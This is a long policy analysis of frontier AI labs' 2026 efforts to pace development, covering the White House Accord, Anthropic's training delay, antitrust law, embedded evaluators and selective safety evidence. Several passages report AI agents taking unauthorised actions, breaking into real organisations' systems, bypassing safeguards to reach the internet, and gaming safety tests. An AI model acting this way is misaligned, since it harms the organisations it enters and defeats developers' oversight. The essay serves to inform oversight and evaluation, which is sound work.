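On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," the petition that blamed competitive pressure for the lack of any slowdown. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier." They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

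*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signatures, almost a quarter of them anonymous. Two days later the total was 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral. No later agreement in 2026 covered as many developers.

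Executives as well as staff supported the statement. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. But signing required little of the executives, because the statement bound nobody to a date, speed or threshold. Jacob Coxon later resigned from Anthropic, a greater personal sacrifice, but his resignation did not limit what the company could train.

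### The summer pauses and Amodei's three steps

Both companies interrupted some training that summer. OpenAI stopped part of its work for two weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in response to two incidents. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government hacking test. A simpler explanation for both pauses than the July statement, which some people in the industry credited, is that each company had a security failure to investigate.

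Despite the pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the model made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. It also quoted Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI could have agreed with him and still wanted to sell the model it had already built.

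Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that month. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend that time on alignment. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

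1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. A company can take that step alone without slowing its training. The slowdown comes in the second and third steps, which depend on other people.

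OpenAI delayed training again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay affected OpenAI's most powerful models and followed the discovery that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. As in the summer, OpenAI slowed down because of a problem in its own systems.

### The White House Accord

President Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and he promised not to "stifle" AI. But in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

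On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which had received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index two months earlier.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the signatories accepted. Each developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

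None of these four layers limits speed, so a developer could comply with all of them and still train its next model faster than its last. The accord might slow companies down indirectly if an auditor found a problem that took months to fix, but the board and managers would decide whether to wait. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal duties, although its text allows that laws might eventually make sense.

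The signatories interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility." On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." The delay would spare OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

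The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. On board oversight, the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

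### The announcements of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. By the company's own account, nothing had gone wrong this time. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

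Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. The worry is that one model will help build a stronger one before anyone has understood the first.

Amodei would like Congress to go further. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

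Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Lotz's account of the essay mentions no new delay at OpenAI.

| | Said | Promised | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow their capability gains | Evaluator access, the accord's controls, a 14-day wait | Paused some training for several weeks; put off pre-training; began working with embedded evaluators |
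| OpenAI | No lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer | The accord's controls | Paused some training for two weeks; delayed training again in September |
| Google, Meta and xAI | Some of their staff signed the July statement | The accord's controls | No training delay in the reports by Lotz and ABC News |

### What the delays cost

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks would use up half the lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment. These include people who work on pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the move could set Anthropic back more than the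 delay itself if they stay in their new roles.

The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's rate of progress. METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at the company's invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all of this progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the same speed, Anthropic would still gain as much in 12 months as it would have gained in 21 months at the old pace. It would actually gain more, because staff can keep improving existing models while pre-training is delayed.

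The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic's research even less, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old one would take a little under 12 with the new one, so they lose about two days. The delay becomes large only if each new model speeds up research enormously, which is also when the wait would be most useful. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step.

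Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. But it is evidence against the idea that a company's share price will automatically fall if it waits. Anthropic could also afford the delay better than most companies, having just raised $81 billion.

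It is hard to judge whether rivals matched Anthropic's delay, because the companies paused different stages of training at different times. Anthropic put off pre-training, while OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had already set it back by about as much time that autumn. If so, the two companies' relative positions barely changed, which is roughly what an agreement between them would have achieved. But this happened by accident, and Google, which was free to continue, may have gained on both.

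### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes it risky for these companies simply to agree on a slower schedule. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors that agree to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to train a stronger model before July, a court might well call them a cartel, because their customers would wait longer for a better product and none of the three would have to worry about the others getting ahead.

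A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court answered that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. The AI companies make a similar argument for pacing when they say that competition makes their product less safe.

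The law allows some other kinds of cooperation. Companies can generally share the details of a security flaw or write common testing standards, because courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. They can also jointly ask the government to regulate them. Each can slow down on its own and hope that the others follow, as long as they have not agreed to do so. This may help explain why the events of 2026 consisted of a joint petition, common standards and separate delays. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

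*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly on safety standards, and that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force that oversees it. The commission is one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, so his involvement may reassure the companies, but it does not exempt them from that law. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

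Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It would have to write the exemption narrowly, because executives allowed to compare training schedules could easily start comparing prices too, and some critics already say that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

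### How anyone would verify a slowdown

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but usually not when it begins training one. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training some new models and planned to spend the next six weeks refining them. If so, the company could describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a sacrifice.

Another reader replied that such a deception would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it. This is a reasonable point, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders who could sue over a false statement. But even if Amodei is telling the truth, outsiders would not know how much the delay slowed the company. They would need to see Anthropic's schedule from before it decided to wait, and to know how it used the computing power in the meantime. Records of chip use could show how much computing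 took place, but it would be harder to tell from them whether the chips were training a stronger model, testing an old one or answering customers.

METR's review suggests that outsiders with inside access can measure a company's pace at least roughly. Embedded evaluators could repeat the measurement and compare it with the company's public statements. They would have to use the same methods at several companies before any company could be confident that the others had slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

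The accord's auditors are supposed to check whether safety controls work, so a company could pass an audit while its capabilities advanced rapidly. The auditors may also face competitive pressure. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless audit firms can't undercut those that do the work properly.

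The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. A limit on pre-training would do little if developers could make the same gains through reinforcement learning. The thresholds in Amodei's proposed law avoid this problem because they are based on what a model can do. But they rely on tests that can detect when a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic said in February that its own tests often could not.

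### Developers outside the agreement

The six signatories could slow down together and still lose ground to companies that did not sign the accord. No Chinese company signed it, and neither did Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral, although some staff at those three had signed the July statement. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough idea of how long the leaders could wait before an outsider caught up. That gap is longer than a six-week delay but shorter than the year or two that Amodei would like.

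This may overstate the danger, because followers depend partly on the leaders. If the leaders stopped advancing, Chinese developers would have less new research to learn from and no newer American models to distil. They could probably still catch up, but to overtake the leaders they would have to make the next advances themselves, with fewer chips.

Amodei's answer to China combines talks with continued restrictions on chip sales, but the restrictions can undermine the talks. Officials in Beijing have little reason to accept limits on their own developers if they suspect the purpose is to keep China behind, and the restrictions make that suspicion reasonable.

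The US and Chinese governments have made one small start. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

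Such a hotline could be valuable in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, officials in Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down or to let anyone inspect its data centres. The leaders also weren't equally worried. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly played down the danger.

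### Whether companies need new rules to slow down

Sacks objects that companies that want to slow down are already free to do so. He is right legally, since no statute requires Anthropic to begin pre-training in November, and its delay shows that a leading company can wait without being forced to. His objection is also a fair criticism of executives who call for restraint while training models as fast as they can.

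When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, it gave the usual reply that a company that slows down alone mainly gives up its position to less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

RogerDearnaley illustrates this reasoning with numbers. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if they build advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. By their estimates, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though going ahead carries a 20% chance of disaster.

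But every company can make the same calculation. If the leaders of OpenAI also give themselves 80% and Anthropic 60%, at least one company is wrong, yet both will keep going. The argument is also much weaker against a delay of a few weeks by a company with a lead of a few months than it is against stopping altogether.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical for another reason. Amodei accepts that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying in front, but counts on the race to the top to make up for it. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate," so getting other companies to match them would not justify the faster pace.

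The events of 2026 partly support both Sacks and his critics. Companies slowed down without new rules, but the longest delay with a stated length was six weeks, between 6% and 12% of the extra time Amodei wants. Three of the four delays followed security incidents. The fourth came from a company with a strong position and plenty of money. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer hold back while a rival was overtaking it. Anthropic could face that choice in January, if another company has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic has not finished its own safety work.

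## Who produces the evidence on AI risk

In January 2027, Anthropic will decide whether its safety work has progressed enough for it to start training its next model. It will rely largely on tests that its own staff designed, ran and interpreted, and outsiders who want to check the decision will depend on much the same tests. Outsiders are in a similar position with every other frontier developer.

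The evidence a company publishes about its own safeguards can mislead people without anyone lying. Suppose a company tests a useless safeguard in 20 honest experiments, each with a 5% chance of making it look effective by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success. If the company publishes only that one, readers will believe the safeguard works. Competition makes selective publication more tempting, because customers and investors compare the company with rivals that may not publish their failures either.

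### Which questions get money

Companies do a growing share of AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one industry author, up from 22% in 2000. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, though universities still produced more of the most-cited research.

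In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178, about one in eight, dealt with safety or reliability. They compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, hallucinations, copyright, and features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

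Alignment research addresses some of the worst risks from AI, and AI companies are well placed to do it. But many of the neglected topics concern products that already earn money. If a company's researchers published a paper showing that its chatbot kept lonely people talking for hours, plaintiffs' lawyers could use it against the company.

A count of papers can't show why a company avoided a topic. It also misses work that companies did but didn't publish. The universities are an imperfect comparison because many of their papers have company co-authors.

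According to TechBriefly (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, told colleagues of a "growing tension between conducting rigorous analysis and serving as an informal promotional entity." TechBriefly also reports that OpenAI refused or cut funding for some projects unrelated to language models. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, replied that combining research with real-world use improves the science by speeding up feedback. That is probably true for questions that real-world use can settle quickly, such as whether users can get past a filter. Real-world use is less helpful for studying slow effects, such as how years of relying on a chatbot affect someone's judgement.

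### Who can examine the models

Academics can query a released model or download an open-weight one, but neither lets them examine earlier versions or see how a company's staff use a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's July escape, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from wider access, but its point about timing is correct whoever does the testing.

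Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how much the evidence on AI risk depends on access to transcripts. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, but someone had set them up wrongly. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

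No university could have done this, because only Anthropic had the transcripts. But Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing to show its records to someone else. The larger search is also limited because Claude reviewed the behaviour of Claude models and might share their blind spots.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall in 2025 is probably due to changes in the index, which introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek that year.

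In the index, developers that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers, and they took the top three places. This fits the idea of a race to the top, at least where customers ask for documents before they buy. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. According to the index, these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little benefit in an excellent one. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored much higher, so a low score may partly reflect unwillingness to do the paperwork.

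Companies rarely say that they are withholding evidence because of competitors, but Anthropic did so in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

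Publishing a method that doubles the speed of AI research would help every rival go faster, which would be bad for both safety and Anthropic's sales. Both are reasons to cut the same material, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular cut. Either way, the public has to take METR's word on one of the most important questions in the field.

### Which tests they choose

Companies that publish test results can still choose which ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A handful of developers knew they could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

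Even identical models would get slightly different scores, because different people vote on them. If the scores vary like chance draws from a bell curve, the best of two will lie about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. In the paper's simulation, entering 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the ranking's scale, the probability that voters prefer one model to another is

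1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is its lead in points. A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of votes. A developer could therefore appear to have a clearly better model than an equally good rival that entered only once.

Fresh votes after release would remove the part of the lead that came from luck, but not any real advantage from having 20 tries at pleasing the voters. The same selection would occur in a system card if, for example, a company ran ten tests of honesty and reported only the four with the best results.

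Another problem is that some safety tests may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of models on general ability, using ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on many of these benchmarks. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only trained a more capable model, which might be more dangerous.

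Newer work also raises the concern that models may learn to do well on safety tests without becoming safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developer. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have made the results less reliable, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

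### How they describe the results

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

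Though trivial as a measurement, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's conditional promise to delay a model concerns a doubling in the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

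Anthropic wrote that threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to it since the previous report. The company also made the measurement and wrote the public summary. It may have acted in good faith, and every summary leaves something out. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which is the only reason outsiders know that the two versions differ. Still, a company that does all of this itself has several opportunities to come out just under a limit, and only an unusually strict company would never use them.

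### What happened when drug makers paid for studies

The funding effect is the tendency of research to favour its funder's interests. The best evidence for it comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

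The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. So the difference in results probably arose in ways those checks miss. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, pick the outcome on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Some sponsors may also have had better products to test.

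Most of these methods are available to AI developers, who choose the question, the test, the comparison and when to publish. American law requires companies to register most drug trials publicly, and the drug regulator can examine the underlying data before it approves a product. Most AI safety tests are not subject to similar requirements or review, so the funding effect could be larger in AI than in medicine.

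The Cochrane figures don't apply to AI safety research, because it has no standard for what counts as a favourable result, whereas a drug trial usually compares two groups of patients on an agreed outcome. The sponsor's interest is also less clear. A drug maker wants evidence that its drug is safe, but an AI developer can benefit from evidence that its model is alarmingly powerful, as the publicity around Claude Mythos suggests. Some developers may also want rules that burden their rivals. Independent funding isn't neutral either, since a donor who fears that AI will escape human control will tend to fund research on that danger.

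Researchers can also repeat many AI tests far more cheaply than they can repeat a drug trial. If a company exaggerates how well a released model resists jailbreaks, someone may disprove the claim within a day. Outsiders can do this only when they can use the model and know the details of the test.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. Developers still have influence over METR because it can't evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

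The terms vary a great deal from one assessment to the next.

| Assessment | What the evaluators could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |
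| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

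Anthropic did not redact anything from the review. However, it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence of the problem with selective publication, because METR compared both versions and found that the public one made the monitoring look better. But it is a single case, and readers can't see the examples to judge how much they matter.

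METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February 2026 report does not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR accepted the overall conclusion but admitted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but an evaluator deciding whether to release a model would not have it.

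Redactions need not always be so damaging. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on their contacts inside a company. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

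The researchers give a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July escape. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

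Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. OpenAI did not say what the three had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being candid.

The effect on other staff may be the same whichever account is right. The three dismissed employees wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will probably tell METR less, and METR may never learn what it missed. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell an evaluator.

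### Embedding evaluators in the companies

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's pacing plan, work inside a company for months, so they can follow a model through training instead of testing it just before release. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

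Anthropic announced the first such team on October 15, 2026, giving six METR employees company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should examine it and share their reasoned conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

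OpenAI followed on November 16, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

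Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. One rule, which looks especially restrictive after the dismissals, bars Apollo from publishing what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A company has a fair reason to want this rule, because employees can be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI withhold information that an evaluator would not find in the files.

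Embedding solves much of the access problem but does less to ensure independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR has disclosed these ties. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify many of the people involved. He also objects to the comparison with banks, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

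The last objection is the most serious. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, and the supervisor can legally force it to fix problems. METR has neither that protection nor that power. Its published criticisms suggest that friendship hasn't silenced it, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator's finding would block a company's major launch.

Commercial ties could also affect this evidence. Apollo sells an AI monitoring product. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If companies choose their evaluators, they may replace a strict one with a more lenient one, and evaluators would then compete to be acceptable to them. Having a public body assign evaluators would remove that incentive, but the body would have to find enough people with the right skills.

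The six METR employees cannot read all of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts themselves, since each would have to read about 80 million. They will rely on AI to do most of the searching and on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to look.

Cotra makes a different objection, which would apply even to a large and fully independent team. An auditor normally checks a company against accepted standards, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape control. She therefore wants evidence about risk to be public, so that many researchers can debate it and work out what the standards should be. An evaluator who sees everything but publishes only a verdict adds little to that debate. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

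### Findings that companies published against their own interest

The companies have a good answer to some of this criticism. They have the models, the computing power and many of the people who know how to test the models, so ignoring their research would discard much of the best evidence. They also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies, and Anthropic reported its four break-ins.

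In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious thing in the document, but notes that most coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low." Anthropic would probably have published neither fact if it had only wanted to reassure people.

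Embarrassing findings that a company publishes about its own models deserve more trust than flattering ones, because the company had a reason to hide them. But they are still a selection of what companies find. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which might have disclosed the breach itself, and Anthropic had an ethical duty to notify the organisations that Claude had entered. Outsiders don't know how many embarrassing results stayed private because there was no victim.

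Competition can also discourage candour. If Anthropic reports a gap in its filters and a rival with the same gap says nothing, customers who read the news will think that Anthropic is the careless one. Anthropic's managers might then put less in the next report. Requiring every developer to disclose the same kinds of failure would make honesty easier, because a company could admit a problem without being the only one to do so.

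## How much evidence policy should wait for

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI's dangers privately, and a government has to pass a law if it wants every developer to report the same kinds of failure. Opponents often object that nobody has proved the danger, but a government that waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that companies would disclose only if a law required it.

Evidence-based AI policy means basing decisions about AI on research and systematic analysis. People use the phrase to claim either that governments should use the best evidence they have, which hardly anyone disputes, or that governments should hold off on rules until the evidence of a risk is strong. The second claim is about the evidentiary standard, which is how strong that evidence must be to justify a rule. Someone who smells gas and leaves the house is using the best evidence available, even though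 the smell doesn't prove that anything will explode.

### How the fight over SB 1047 joined the two claims

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have restricted AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling "critical harm," such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

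Many critics attacked the evidence behind SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). On September 24, seventeen researchers made a more careful version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy," the evidence of the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard." They did not say whether SB 1047 failed that test, but they cited the dispute over it as a sign that experts lacked a shared evidence base.

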